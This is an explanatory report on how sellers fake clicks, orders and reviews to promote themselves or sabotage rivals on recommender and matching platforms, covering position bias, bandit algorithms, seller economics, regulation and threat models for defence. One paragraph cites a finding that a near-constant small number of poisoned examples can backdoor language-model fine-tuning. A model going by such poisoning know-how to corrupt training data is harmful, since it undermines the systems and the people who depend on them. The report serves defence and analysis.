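# How competitors manipulate feedback on recommendation and matching platforms, and how platforms can defend against it

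## How feedback decides who is seen

Online marketplaces, recommender systems (software that picks films, songs, articles or products for each user) and matching platforms such as lodging or freelance-work sites all hold far more than any one user will look at, so they have to choose what to show first. They learn this largely from what earlier users did. Products tend to move up when people click and buy them, and down when people skip them. Sellers, creators and workers depend on exposure, the share of users' attention that the platform gives each of them through rank, recommendation or matching. Some try to change who gets it by faking feedback. *To Brush or Not to Brush*, a study of merchants who place fake orders for their own goods, cites an Alibaba vice-president's estimate that some 1.2 million merchants, about 17% of those on the company's Chinese marketplace Taobao, faked 500 million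 transactions in 2013.

### Who can influence which signals

Feedback here means any signal the platform learns from: clicks, ratings, purchases, reviews, acceptances or reported preferences. Most of it comes from users. Amazon's help page *Searching and Browsing for Items* lists "how often an item was bought" among the factors in the default order of search results, along with price, description and delivery speed. Airbnb (2022) told its hosts that a listing's popularity depends on how often guests book it, visit its page and add it to their wish lists. Hosts also supply feedback, because Airbnb counts how fast they answer and how often they accept reservations.

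Sellers legitimately control their prices, photographs and speed of reply, but clicks, orders and reviews are supposed to come from other people. A seller can, however, open extra accounts or pay a click farm, a firm that supplies users who click as instructed. These accounts can visit a rival's page as easily as the seller's own. False feedback is feedback that someone produces or withholds to change exposure rather than to express a real user's choice. It is called promotion when it is meant to increase the exposure of the manipulator's own item, and sabotage when it is meant to reduce a rival's.

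The platform influences the signals too, without any bad intent, because users can only click on what it shows them.

### Rank brings clicks, and clicks bring rank

People click on the top items in a list partly because they are at the top. This position bias is hard to measure on ordinary platforms, where the top items are usually better anyway. The cleanest evidence comes from platforms that shuffled their lists. In a dataset from 2012 and 2013, the travel site Expedia ordered hotels at random in about 30% of searches. *Trade-Offs Between Ranking Objectives* (Greminger, 2022) estimates from 51,510 of these random lists that moving a hotel from the middle of an average list to the top adds 1.82 percentage points to its click-through rate, the share of displays that lead to a click. That is about 40% of the average rate of 4.39%. For bookings, the gain was about 38% of the average rate. Cheap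 hotels gained much more than expensive ones, and hotels that people liked regardless of position gained more than the rest.

The pattern also appears in article recommendations. *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems* (2018) analyzed ten million recommendations of related articles, some of them shown in shuffled order. On Sowiport, a digital library, the top position drew 53% more clicks than it would have without position bias. In JabRef, a reference manager, it drew 87% more.

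*The Power of Rankings*, Ursu's 2018 analysis of the same Expedia data, found that rank changes which hotels people look at but, once they have looked, has no effect on what they buy. A manipulator who gains rank therefore gets more people to look at a product, but doesn't make those who look more likely to buy it. In the paid experiments in *Consumer Inferences from Product Rankings*, however, participants favoured the top places partly because looking further takes effort and partly because they expected to find better products there. To that extent, a falsely promoted item also benefits from people's trust in the platform's ranking.

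The standard description of how people read a list is the cascade model. A user starts at the top, considers each item in turn, and stops at the first acceptable one. Craswell and Taylor (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, altered the rankings of a major search engine, recorded the clicks, and found that this model explained position bias in the early ranks better than the alternatives they tried. Write w₁, w₂ and so on for the chance that the item in each place attracts someone who considers it. Then

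P(user considers place k) = (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂) … (1 − wₖ₋₁)

Suppose two products, A and B, have true click rates of 0.30 and 0.25. If A is listed first, 100 visitors give it 30 clicks on average, and the other 70 go on to B and give it 17.5. If B is listed first, it gets 25 clicks, and the remaining 75 visitors give A 22.5. B is the weaker product, but it gets more clicks than A when it is listed first, so a platform that ranked by raw click counts would keep it there.

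*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) adds an exit probability to the model, since real users may leave after rejecting an item. If half of those who reject the first product leave, A in second place drops to about 11 clicks per 100 visitors. The platform's total clicks now also depend on the order. Without exits, both orders yield 47.5 clicks per 100 visitors. With exits, the right order yields 38.75 and the wrong one 36.25.

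The cascade model allows each user only one click, and *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) points out that from the fourth result down it predicted Craswell's data worse than a model with no position bias. It does best at the very top, where most of the competition is. A platform can also use the model to interpret clicks. Someone who clicked the third item presumably considered and rejected the first two, so a false click on the third item also counts against the two above it, as Golrezaei and colleagues note.

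Rankings and clicks form a loop. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) describes how the platform uses the clicks on each list to update its estimate of each item's relevance, then builds later lists from that estimate. A small early difference can then grow. *Good Question!* (2026) recounts an experiment by Muchnik and colleagues on a social news site, in which a single positive vote raised final ratings by 25%. The experiment comes close to directly measuring the effect one piece of false feedback can have, though the increase came from people following each other's opinions and not from a ranking algorithm.

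A platform cannot simply remove the loop as if it were a defect. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) observes that the loop also carries good items to more people, and that the main difficulty is telling whether an item is popular because of its quality or because the system made it popular. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) reports earlier work in which ranking by popularity helped quality under some conditions and hindered it under others.

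### Learning by trying: bandit algorithms

A product that nobody sees gets no clicks, so a platform that relied on past clicks alone would never discover that a new product is good. Platforms therefore have to show some items to learn about them (exploration) while mostly showing those that already look best (exploitation). The usual mathematical model of this problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machines in an example where a gambler chooses among several with unknown payoffs. A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks an option, gets feedback only on that option, and learns which option is best. Each option is called an arm, which here is usually a product, a seller or a worker.

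Suppose for now that the platform has one place to fill. After some views, each product has an average click rate, which may differ from its true rate by chance. A confidence interval is a range around the average that very probably contains the true rate, and it narrows as views accumulate. The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule ranks products by the top of their intervals and shows the highest-ranked one. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as taking an "optimistic, yet statistically plausible" view of every option. A product can therefore win the place either because people click on it often or because the platform has too little data to rule it out.

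In the version that Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives, with T visitors in all and n(a) views so far of product a, the score is

UCB(a) = average(a) + √(2 ln T / n(a))

The square root is the confidence radius, half the width of the interval. For a fixed number of views, the chance that the true rate lies outside the interval is at most 2/T⁴, which is negligible.

Suppose T is 100,000 and the observed averages for A and B equal their true rates.

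| Situation | Product | Views | Clicks | Average | Radius | UCB score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal views | A | 400 | 120 | 0.30 | 0.240 | 0.540 |
| | B | 400 | 100 | 0.25 | 0.240 | 0.490 |
| Unequal views | A | 500 | 150 | 0.30 | 0.215 | 0.515 |
| | B | 300 | 75 | 0.25 | 0.277 | 0.527 |

When A and B have equal views, A scores higher and the next visitor sees A. When B has fewer views, it scores higher despite its lower average because the platform has less data on it. After about 29 more views at the same click rate, B's score falls below A's and the platform shows A again.

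The intervals are so wide that A's and B's would stop overlapping only after roughly 37,000 views each, so for most of the time this platform runs, chance could explain a difference of five clicks per hundred. The width also depends partly on the choice of formula. *Cascading Bandits* (Kveton, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2015), which extended UCB from a single place to whole lists, uses the radius √(1.5 ln t / n), where t counts only the visitors so far. In the unequal case above, at 800 visitors, this radius gives A 0.442 and B 0.433, so the next visitor sees A.

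Regret measures the cost of learning. It is the reward lost compared with always making the best choice:

R(T) = μ* × T − (μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(a_T))

where μ* is the best true click rate and μ(aₜ) is the true rate of the product that visitor t saw. Every view of B costs 0.05 clicks, so the 300 views in the table cost 15. Tossing a coin for each of 100,000 visitors would cost 2,500.

What makes UCB attractive is how slowly its regret grows. For these two products, the bound that Kveton and colleagues prove works out at about 2,770 lost clicks over 100,000 visitors, which is no better than the coin. But over ten million visitors the bound rises only to about 3,900, while the coin loses 250,000. (These are worst-case guarantees, and actual losses are usually smaller.)

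All of this assumes, as Slivkins states, that each reward is drawn independently from its arm's fixed distribution. A confidence interval accounts for random variation in the clicks, but not for someone choosing them. Golrezaei and colleagues prove that a comparatively tiny number of fake users can keep UCB choosing the wrong product.

### Live learning and batch training

A bandit algorithm updates its scores after each click, which may change what the next visitor sees. Other systems learn in batches. The platform stores clicks, ratings and purchases, periodically trains a model on them, and uses that model unchanged until the next training. Kveton and colleagues draw this contrast for web search, where an engine can fit a model of user behaviour to historical click data or choose each list based on clicks on earlier lists. A platform may well do both, training a model overnight and using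 a bandit algorithm to adjust the top places during the day.

For a defender, the two settings differ mostly in timing. In a live system, early feedback has a disproportionate effect because it decides which products are shown and therefore which ones gather more data. A manipulator can also watch the ranking respond and adjust. In a batch system, inserting false records is called data poisoning. The records have no effect until the model is trained, which gives the platform time to inspect them. Once the model has learned from them, however, the error stays until the next training. It can also affect users who never interacted with the item, because these models infer one person's tastes from other people's. Exposure and feedback still influence each other in a batch system, but only as often as the model is retrained. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes how biases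 in the data "accumulate and propagate across iterations".

Matching platforms have limited places, and either side can refuse a match. A flat can host only one party a night and a worker can do only so many jobs, whereas a million people can buy the same song. *Search, Matching, and the Role of Digital Marketplace Design in Enabling Trade* (Fradkin, 2017) shows that attempted bookings on Airbnb sometimes fail because availability is uncertain or hosts reject guests. Some matching systems ask both sides to rank each other and then compute a stable matching, in which no two participants both prefer each other to their assigned partners. In these systems, the rankings are the feedback that participants can falsify.

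### Why the platform cannot just discard false feedback

Golrezaei and colleagues study a simple version of the problem, in which F of T visitors are fake. The platform sees what each visitor clicked and where each one left, but not which visitors are fake, so it cannot discard only the fake visitors' clicks.

False feedback is often hard to filter out because it can look like chance variation. Suppose 15 false clicks raised B's record from 75 clicks in 300 views to 90, level with A. An honest product with a true click rate of 0.25 would get 90 or more clicks in about 3% of such samples, so among 10,000 honest products like B, nearly 300 would look just as suspicious. Purchases are a stronger signal and cost more to fake than clicks, but *To Brush or Not to Brush* reports that platforms' efforts to detect fake orders have often had limited success, in part because the orders involve real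 parcels and real deliveries.

The feedback loop compounds the effect of false clicks. Once they have raised a product's ranking, more real users see it and some click. A filter for false feedback would not remove these later clicks, and should not, because they are honest. But the product would not have received them without the false ones. Even if the platform found and deleted every fake account a month later, its records would still favour the manipulator.

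## Working out who gains from false feedback

A platform cannot watch every seller equally closely, so it helps to know which ones stand to profit from false feedback. Buying false feedback resembles an ordinary investment. The seller pays now, earns extra sales for as long as the added exposure lasts, and risks a penalty.

### The calculation

Manipulation pays when

V > n × c + p × L

V is the value of the exposure gained, or the extra genuine sales multiplied by the profit on each. The seller buys n pieces of false feedback for c each. L is what the seller loses if the platform or a regulator steps in (a fine, a closed account, customers put off by a public warning), and p is the chance of that.

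Take a promotion first, with illustrative numbers. A seller charges $33 for a product that costs $12 to make and ship, pays the marketplace $5 per sale, and keeps $16. The seller then refunds 20 people who buy the product and give it five stars. Each of these reviews costs the seller $17 and not $33, because the sale brought in the money that the refund pays out, and only the goods and the marketplace's fee are lost. Suppose the better ranking brings five extra genuine sales a week for ten weeks, and the seller runs a 5% risk of losing a listing worth $5,000. The profit is

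$800 − $340 − $250 = $210

Small changes can turn this into a loss. If the risk is 10%, the seller loses $40. If it stays at 5% but the platform restores the old ranking after five weeks, the seller loses $190.

Now suppose the same seller attacks a rival that also charges $33. To post a false one-star review as a real buyer, the attacker must pay the rival the full $33. Suppose 20 such reviews lose the rival 100 sales over ten weeks, and 40 of those customers buy from the attacker while the rest go elsewhere or buy nothing. The table compares the two on a site that accepts reviews only from buyers and on one where anyone can post, assuming a false review there costs $3.

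| Illustrative case | Extra sales | Value | Cost of feedback | Expected penalty | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, buyers only | 50 | $800 | $340 | $250 | $210 |
| Sabotage, buyers only | 40 | $640 | $660 | $250 | −$270 |
| Promotion, anyone can post | 50 | $800 | $60 | $250 | $490 |
| Sabotage, anyone can post | 40 | $640 | $60 | $250 | $330 |

Sabotage earns more than promotion if the attacker gains more than 50 of the rival's 100 lost customers on the open site, or more than 70 on the buyers-only site. The number to estimate is therefore the share of lost customers who go to the attacker. This share is largest when two sellers are close substitutes with few others nearby, such as two hotels on the same street.

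If products A and B from the earlier example are the only two on a list, demoting A gives B the same 7.5 extra clicks per 100 visitors as promoting B, because either one swaps their order. But a seller in fifth place can pass four rivals by promoting one product, and would have to sabotage all four to get the same result. Sabotage is more attractive when the seller's own ratings are already close to the maximum, because promotion can add little, or when a false complaint can get the rival suspended, which stops all of the rival's sales. The same arithmetic applies to drivers and freelancers, with jobs in place of sales.

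### What promotion earned on Amazon

The most direct evidence on promotion comes from *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews*, in which He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed sellers buying reviews. Amazon sellers recruit reviewers in private Facebook groups and refund the purchase once the reviewer posts a five-star review. In 2020 the researchers found about 23 such groups on an average day, with some 16,000 members each and 568 requests for reviews per group per day. Between October 2019 and June 2020 their assistants picked out about 1,500 of the advertised products, and the researchers then tracked each product's reviews, sales and search position on Amazon.

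Once recruiting began, average weekly ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars, the number of new reviews nearly doubled, and sales rose from about 16 units a week to about 20. Some of those extra units went to the paid reviewers themselves, so genuine sales rose by less. The sellers also cut prices and bought more advertising at around the same time, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show that the reviews caused the sales. To isolate the effect of manipulation, He and colleagues used a period in which Amazon sharply but temporarily changed its policy on deleting reviews, and found that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales.

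The gains in ratings and sales faded within weeks of the end of a campaign, but search position, which improved when recruiting began, had barely slipped two months after it stopped. Amazon deleted about 43% of the reviews on products that recruited, against 23% on the others. But half of the deleted reviews had been up for more than 53 days, and the median campaign lasted six days. The researchers saw no sign that Amazon banned the sellers or lowered their products in search. They suggest that lowering a product's rank when Amazon deletes its fake reviews could make the practice highly unprofitable. In the illustrative promotion above, resetting the rank after 53 days would cut the seller's profit from $210 to about $16.

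Few of these sellers were newcomers trying to get noticed. Only 94 of the 1,500 products sought fake reviews in their first month on Amazon, though their median age was five months, compared with 15 months for competing products. Their average rating was already 4.4 stars, slightly higher than their competitors', and only 14% were below four stars, so a platform that checked only badly rated products would miss most of them. Almost none came from well-known brands. Sales had typically been falling in the weeks before the campaign.

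He et al. conclude that mostly low-quality products use fake reviews. After sellers stopped recruiting fake reviewers, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, most of all among the youngest products. This is evidence against an older theory that good products might gain most from fake praise because real customers would go on to confirm it, in which case fake reviews would work much like advertising.

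### Two rivals who can both fake orders

A seller's gain also depends on what rivals do. The model in *To Brush or Not to Brush* has two sellers, one with a more popular product than the other. Each decides whether to place one fake order for its own product before two customers arrive, one after the other. The platform ranks the products by sales and by its imperfect knowledge of their popularity, and customers have to make an effort to look at the lower-ranked one. If that effort is slight, customers find the product they prefer wherever it is ranked, and neither seller places a fake order. Otherwise the outcome depends on c, the cost of a fake order, which includes the difficulty added by audits and penalties.

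Every customer buys exactly one of the two products, so whatever one seller gains the other loses. Let a be the number of sales that the popular seller gains by faking feedback when the weaker one does not, and b the number it saves by faking when the weaker one does. The weaker seller gains b by faking alone and saves a by faking in response. The popular seller usually leads already and has more to lose than to gain, so b is larger than a.

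If a fake order costs less than a, both sellers fake and their orders cancel out. If it costs more than b, neither does. In between, each fakes some of the time, and the probabilities at which neither can do better by changing course are

popular seller: (b − c) / (b − a)

weaker seller: (c − a) / (b − a)

Suppose a is 0.2 sales and b is 0.4. When the cost of a fake order rises from 0.25 to 0.35, the popular seller's probability of faking drops from 75% to 25%, and the weaker seller's rises from 25% to 75%. The weaker seller fakes more often because the higher cost makes its rival less likely to fake orders to defend its position.

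A platform that makes faking somewhat more expensive may therefore just shift it to the worse product. Near the top of the middle range of costs, customers can end up worse off than if the platform had ignored sales. Ranking by recent sales instead of all past sales does not reliably fix this, because the popular seller then fakes less but the weaker one sometimes fakes more. When both sellers can fake again before the second customer arrives, fear of retaliation keeps them honest over part of the range, and a higher cost can remove that fear and lead them to start faking.

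These results depend on a very small market with a fixed number of sales, where fake orders change a product's ranking but not what customers think of it. Measurements from real marketplaces are more mixed. *To Brush or Not to Brush* cites a study by Xu and colleagues that identified more than 11,000 Taobao sellers faking orders within two months. The platform detected and materially penalized only a small proportion of them. The paper also cites an analysis of over 300,000 products by Wang and colleagues, which found that fake orders brought traffic in the short run but hurt the products' performance in the long run.

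Osborne (2026) describes a situation similar to the case where both sellers fake feedback and gain nothing. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power, Osborne writes that honest sellers who lose ground to competitors with fake reviews have no real recourse and are tempted to buy fake reviews themselves. For these sellers, V is mostly the value of sales they would otherwise lose.

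### When sellers attack rivals

Sabotage is harder to study because the false feedback appears on the victim's page. *Promotional Reviews* (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares reviews of the same hotels on Expedia, where only customers could post, and TripAdvisor, where anyone could. A hotel's real quality should show on both sites, so a hotel that does worse on TripAdvisor may have been a target. The sites may also attract different travellers, so the researchers tested whether the gap depended on the neighbouring hotels.

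They argued that an independent hotel whose owner has no other property gains most from faking reviews, and a branded chain hotel whose owner has many gains least, since a scandal at one hotel can reduce bookings at the rest of the chain, which makes L larger. The neighbours of hotels with a strong incentive to fake did have more negative reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia. The calculation predicts this pattern because false reviews are cheap to post on TripAdvisor, the open site, and a good share of the guests who avoid one hotel are likely to end up in the one beside it. The comparison shows only a difference between groups of hotels, so it can't be used to identify any single review as false.

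*Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) studied restaurants on Yelp, using reviews that Yelp's filter had marked as suspicious as a proxy for fake ones. A restaurant was more likely to fake reviews when it had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Chains, which benefit less from Yelp, were less likely to do it. Restaurants received more fake negative reviews when they faced more competition. Because mistakes in Yelp's filter could affect these results, the paper also examined businesses caught soliciting reviews.

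The Yelp restaurants had weak reputations, while the Amazon products had good ones. He and colleagues acknowledge that earlier, unobserved campaigns may have already raised the Amazon ratings, which could explain part of the difference. Both groups had recently run into trouble, with the restaurants getting bad reviews and the products losing sales, so a sudden decline is probably a better warning sign than a low rating.

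Sabotage can also backfire. *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) examined 58 million reviews of 40,570 apps that had reached the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple had filtered out roughly 10% of the reviews, and the researchers classed 86% of those as manipulated, with the help of a language model. A doubling of an app's manipulated five-star reviews was associated with a rise of 82 places in the rankings within a week, and a doubling of its manipulated one-star reviews with a rise of 68.

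The researchers think users could spot and ignore the fake one-star reviews because they read less like real ones, while the additional reviews still made the app more visible. The effect was weaker for paid apps and for apps other than games, where people presumably read reviews more carefully. It turned negative after about a month as Apple removed reviews, and the distortion took up to six months to clear completely. Another possible explanation is that attackers may target apps that are already becoming more popular.

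If Gu and colleagues are right, an attacker on such a platform pays to help the rival. But false feedback can still hurt the rival on a platform whose algorithm ranks products by average click rate, because each false visit without a click lowers the average and no reader gets the chance to discount it. Even for reviews, opinions differ about which fakes are most dangerous. University of South Florida (2025) describes research on fake reviews by Yin and co-authors, who advise platforms to prioritize fake negative reviews.

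### How much false feedback there is

The largest recent count of fake reviews comes from Trustpilot, a site where people review businesses. It removed 7.8 million reviews as fake in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million it received, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026). It removed 4.5 million in 2024. Osborne describes a market in fake Amazon and Google reviews that operates openly, often through other large platforms such as Facebook.

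Removals do not measure prevalence, because a platform counts only what it removes:

removals = (share of fakes found × fakes) + (share of honest reviews wrongly removed × honest reviews)

Very different situations can produce the same number of removals. Suppose 10 million of Trustpilot's 70 million reviews were fake, and it caught 70% of them while wrongly removing 0.8 million honest ones. It would report 7.8 million removals. It would report the same number if only 6 million were fake and it caught 95% of them but wrongly removed 2.1 million honest ones. About 14% of reviews are fake in the first case and 9% in the second. Similarly, the rise in removals from 4.5 to 7.8 million could reflect more fakes, better detection, a stricter policy or more reviews overall. Trustpilot's statement that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fake reviews can only refer to fakes that it found,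 automatically or otherwise.

The other counts have the same weakness. Luca and Zervas report that Yelp filtered roughly 16% of restaurant reviews, against Apple's 10% in China, but Yelp may have had a stricter filter. On Amazon, nearly a quarter of the reviews disappeared even from products for which the researchers had not seen anyone recruiting reviewers. Some of those sellers may have recruited elsewhere, and some of the deleted reviews may have been honest. A count made at the end of a month also leaves out the fakes that the platform finds two months later.

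To estimate who gains from false feedback, a platform needs to know how likely it is to catch a given faker, but not precisely how common faking is. One way to measure that likelihood is to collect cases independently, as the Amazon researchers did, and check how many the platform's own systems noticed.

### What detection costs the seller

*Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (Scripps News, October 2026) describes a George Mason University study of the "Consumer Alert" banner, which Yelp puts on the page of a business it suspects of manipulating reviews, typically for about 90 days. George Mason University (2026) presents the study as an answer to how much getting caught hurts a business. The study measures something different from the research that finds gains from fake reviews, although the two seem to conflict.

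In the calculation's terms, the George Mason study is about L, and the Amazon study is about V for sellers whom Amazon mostly left unpunished. Both can be right, because fake praise can raise sales until the platform exposes it and then cost the business heavily. Whether it pays on average depends on p. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, by Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, likewise finds that consumers penalize businesses that receive alerts.

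On Yelp, p appears to have been low. Retail Brew's *Yelp names and shames with crackdown on fake reviews* (2023) reports just over 4,900 alerts on US companies since 2012, or about 450 a year. In 2022, Yelp removed more than 700,000 reviews for breaking its rules. One business can account for many reviews, but a faker was evidently far more likely to lose some reviews than to get an alert. Yi Cao, the accounting professor behind the George Mason study, told Scripps News that Yelp relies substantially on reports from consumers and business owners to find fake reviews. Yin and co-authors consider such reports largely ineffective.

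The platform's own interests also affect p. Watson and colleagues find that alerts improve the reputation of the platform that issues them, which gives it a reason to issue more. But a marketplace that takes a cut of each sale also earns money from sales that fake reviews bring in. Osborne reports that Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews and ratings, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake reviews up. The bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

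Sellers may face legal penalties in addition to any action the platform takes. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule of October 2024 bars the sale and purchase of fake consumer reviews, with penalties of up to almost $52,000 per violation, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. If each of the 20 reviews in the promotion example counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be about $1.04 million. The seller in that example makes $460 before penalties, so even a one-in-2,000 chance of paying the maximum would make the promotion lose money on average.

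Penalties in practice can be far smaller. In 2013, 19 companies agreed with New York's attorney general to stop commissioning fake reviews and faced fines totaling $350,000, an average of about $18,400 each, as Boston University's *Yelp reviews can you trust them* recounts. A fine of that size would deter the same seller only if the chance of paying it were above 2.5%. A restaurant may have much more at stake. Selina Wang, in the *Harvard Crimson*, cites an earlier estimate by Luca that one more star on Yelp raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9%. For an illustrative restaurant that takes in $500,000 a year, that is an extra $25,000 to $45,000 in annual revenue, though only part of it is profit.

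The United Kingdom has banned fake reviews since April 2025 under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act. Sites that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps against fake ones. The Competition and Markets Authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without first going to court. Because the limit is tied to turnover, a fine can be significant for a large platform as well as a small seller. The authority has directed much of its effort at platforms, and Osborne notes that it has opened several investigations into some of the largest.

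Sellers and brokers abroad are harder for courts to reach, and many of those active in the Canadian market are outside Canada. Osborne wants regulators to make platforms impose harsher penalties themselves, including bans, lower placement in search results and warnings to consumers. These make up most of the expected penalty for a seller whom courts are unlikely to reach.

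## Writing down the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of what a manipulator wants, which feedback it can alter, what it knows, when it acts and how much it can do. A platform needs one before it tests or chooses a defence, because a proof that an algorithm tolerates false feedback holds only under its assumptions. An algorithm that works well when sellers inflate their own clicks may fail when a few sellers can also corrupt a rival's click data.

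### Goals, reach and knowledge

The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) separates attacks that make all of a system's recommendations worse from attacks that promote or demote particular items. It attributes the first kind mainly to the platform's competitors and the second to individual vendors. A seller has little to gain from making all recommendations worse, so many marketplaces can give the first kind of attack a low priority.

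An important part of the threat model is which items' feedback the manipulator can alter. *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation* (Feng, Parkes and Xu, 2019) lets each seller alter only the feedback on its own item, as when a restaurant gives away free dishes to bring customers back. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) lets the adversary alter the feedback on any item. In its example of sabotage, a bot repeatedly makes searches that trigger a certain advertisement and never clicks on it, so that the advertisement looks unpopular and its competitor moves up.

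Feng and colleagues prove that if nobody can lower the feedback on the best arm, the regret of UCB and two other standard algorithms grows no faster than the total manipulation or K ln T, whichever is larger, where K is the number of arms and T is the number of rounds. If an adversary can lower that feedback, a manipulation budget that grows only in proportion to ln T can make UCB's regret grow in proportion to T.

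Golrezaei and colleagues explain that when false clicks make a poor product look good, the platform shows it, real users pass it over, and its average click rate falls again. But when false visits without clicks make the best product look bad, the platform stops showing it and so collects no more data that could correct the mistake.

Published models also differ in what the manipulator knows. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) first assumes that the attacker knows both the recommendation algorithm and the table of users' ratings. It then tests attacks in which the attacker doesn't know the algorithm's parameters (grey-box) or the algorithm itself (black-box).

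"Black box" can describe attackers with quite different access. *IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who does not know the model but has some of the platform's data, perhaps from a public release, and trains a substitute model on it. *AlignPoison* (2026) assumes an attacker who has no real user histories but can submit any history to the recommender, see the top results and read the whole catalogue. A threat model that lists what the manipulator can see is safer than one that relies on the label.

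An adaptive attacker also uses what it observes during the attack. Golrezaei and colleagues assume that one entity controls all the fake users and looks at the whole history so far before deciding whether the next visitor is fake and what that visitor does. The sellers in Feng and colleagues' model also adapt, but each knows only its own history.

### Four ways to limit the manipulator

No algorithm can learn anything if all its feedback is false, so every threat model needs a limit.

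**Number of fake users (F).** At most F of the T visits are fake. A fake visitor can click on any one product, or leave at any point in the list without clicking. F suits clicks and orders because they either happen or don't. It also corresponds to n, the number of pieces of false feedback in the cost calculation.

**Corruption budget (C).** Let rₜ(a) be the reward, between 0 and 1, that arm a would honestly have produced in round t, and r′ₜ(a) the reward after the adversary has altered it. Lykouris and colleagues require that

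Σₜ maxₐ |r′ₜ(a) − rₜ(a)| ≤ C

C is the largest change to any arm in each round, added up over all rounds. It suits graded feedback such as star ratings. If a platform converts one to five stars into a scale from 0 to 1, each additional star adds 0.25. A budget of 100 then lets an attacker change 100 ratings from one star to five, or 400 from four to five. F would count 100 false ratings in the first case and 400 in the second.

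A false visit can change a click by at most 1, so C is never larger than F when the feedback is clicks. *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) counts only changes to the items on display, and describes the result as conceptually aligned with the fake-user model. C doesn't mean the same thing in every paper. In *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026), it is the number of altered rounds, which is closer to F.

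**Per-seller budget (Bᵢ).** Feng and colleagues let seller i add an amount αₜ to its own reward whenever the platform picks it, provided that

Σₜ |αₜ| ≤ Bᵢ

The total B is the sum over sellers. This fits refunds, discounts and gifts to real customers, but not a site where anyone can review anything.

**Fraction of false records.** For batch training, Mao and colleagues divide the number of accounts that the attacker controls by the number of users in the training data. They cap this fraction at 0.1%, or 1,000 accounts on a platform with a million users, because accounts cost money and many sites restrict how many one device can register. The threat model also needs to limit what each account does. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, for example, caps the number of items that each fake user rates.

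The fraction of accounts an attacker controls can mislead when given alone. MovieLens 1M, a common test dataset of film ratings, has about 6,000 users, so 0.05% of them is three accounts. On large datasets, a tiny fraction may be enough. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports fine-tuning runs on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. At all three sizes, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for the attack to succeed more than 80% of the time. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest. These experiments used language models, so the numbers don't carry over to recommenders, but they are a good reason to write down the count as well as the fraction.

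### Before or after the platform chooses

Two adversaries with the same budget can do very different amounts of damage, depending on when they act. Kang, Hsieh and Lee (2023), in *Robust Lipschitz Bandits to Adversarial Corruptions*, call an adversary weak if it must decide on its changes before it sees which arm the platform has picked, and strong if it decides afterwards. The weak adversary may still know a great deal. In the model of Lykouris and colleagues, it knows the probability of each pick, though not the pick itself. (The names vary. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, call these two the medium and the strong adversary, while Yang, Hajiesmaili and colleagues, in *Adversarial Bandits with Corruptions*, call them oblivious and targeted.)

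Suppose a platform picks one of ten products at random for each of 1,000 visitors, and an adversary wants to erase every click on product A. A strong adversary sees each choice before acting, so it only has to target the roughly 100 visitors who are shown A. A weak adversary has to act before the choice, so it must corrupt A's reward for all 1,000 visitors, about ten times as many. Wang and colleagues prove the general result that, with K products, a strong adversary can do K times as much harm as a weak one with the same budget. Many robust algorithms rely on random choice for protection, which doesn't help against an adversary who acts after the choice is made.

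A strong adversary can also save its budget for when it will have the most effect. Algorithms that choose at random often give extra weight to feedback on rarely shown options. If a product is shown to one visitor in 100, each click on it may count as 100 clicks, to make up for the visitors who never saw it. Di and Gu (2026) point out in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* that an adversary can wait until such an option is shown, when each unit of its budget moves the estimate much further.

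For a strong adversary, C usually counts only changes to the arm the platform picked, so the same value of C can mean something different in the two models.

It isn't obvious whether a click farm is a weak or a strong adversary. Lykouris and colleagues use click fraud as an example of the weak kind, and Yang and colleagues use it as an example of the strong kind. A fake visitor sees the page before deciding whether to click, as a strong adversary would. But the farm uses up a visit even when the page shows the wrong product, whereas malware that alters real users' clicks can wait for the right product without using up anything. The distinction largely disappears with a deterministic rule like UCB, because anyone who knows the rule and the history can work out the next pick. A defender who is unsure should assume the adversary is strong.

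### Malice or self-interest

The models of F and C belong to an adversarial tradition, which assumes that the manipulator may do anything within its budget. Work in this tradition can bound regret whatever the manipulator does, including things that make no commercial sense. Golrezaei and colleagues make no assumption about what the fake users are trying to achieve.

The guarantee weakens as the budget grows. Wang and colleagues show that a strong adversary can make any algorithm lose an amount on the order of K × C, where K is the number of products and C is the budget. With ten products, a budget of around a tenth of all visits may therefore make the guarantee useless. The adversarial models also take the budget as given, although sellers would presumably buy fewer false clicks if a better algorithm made them less profitable.

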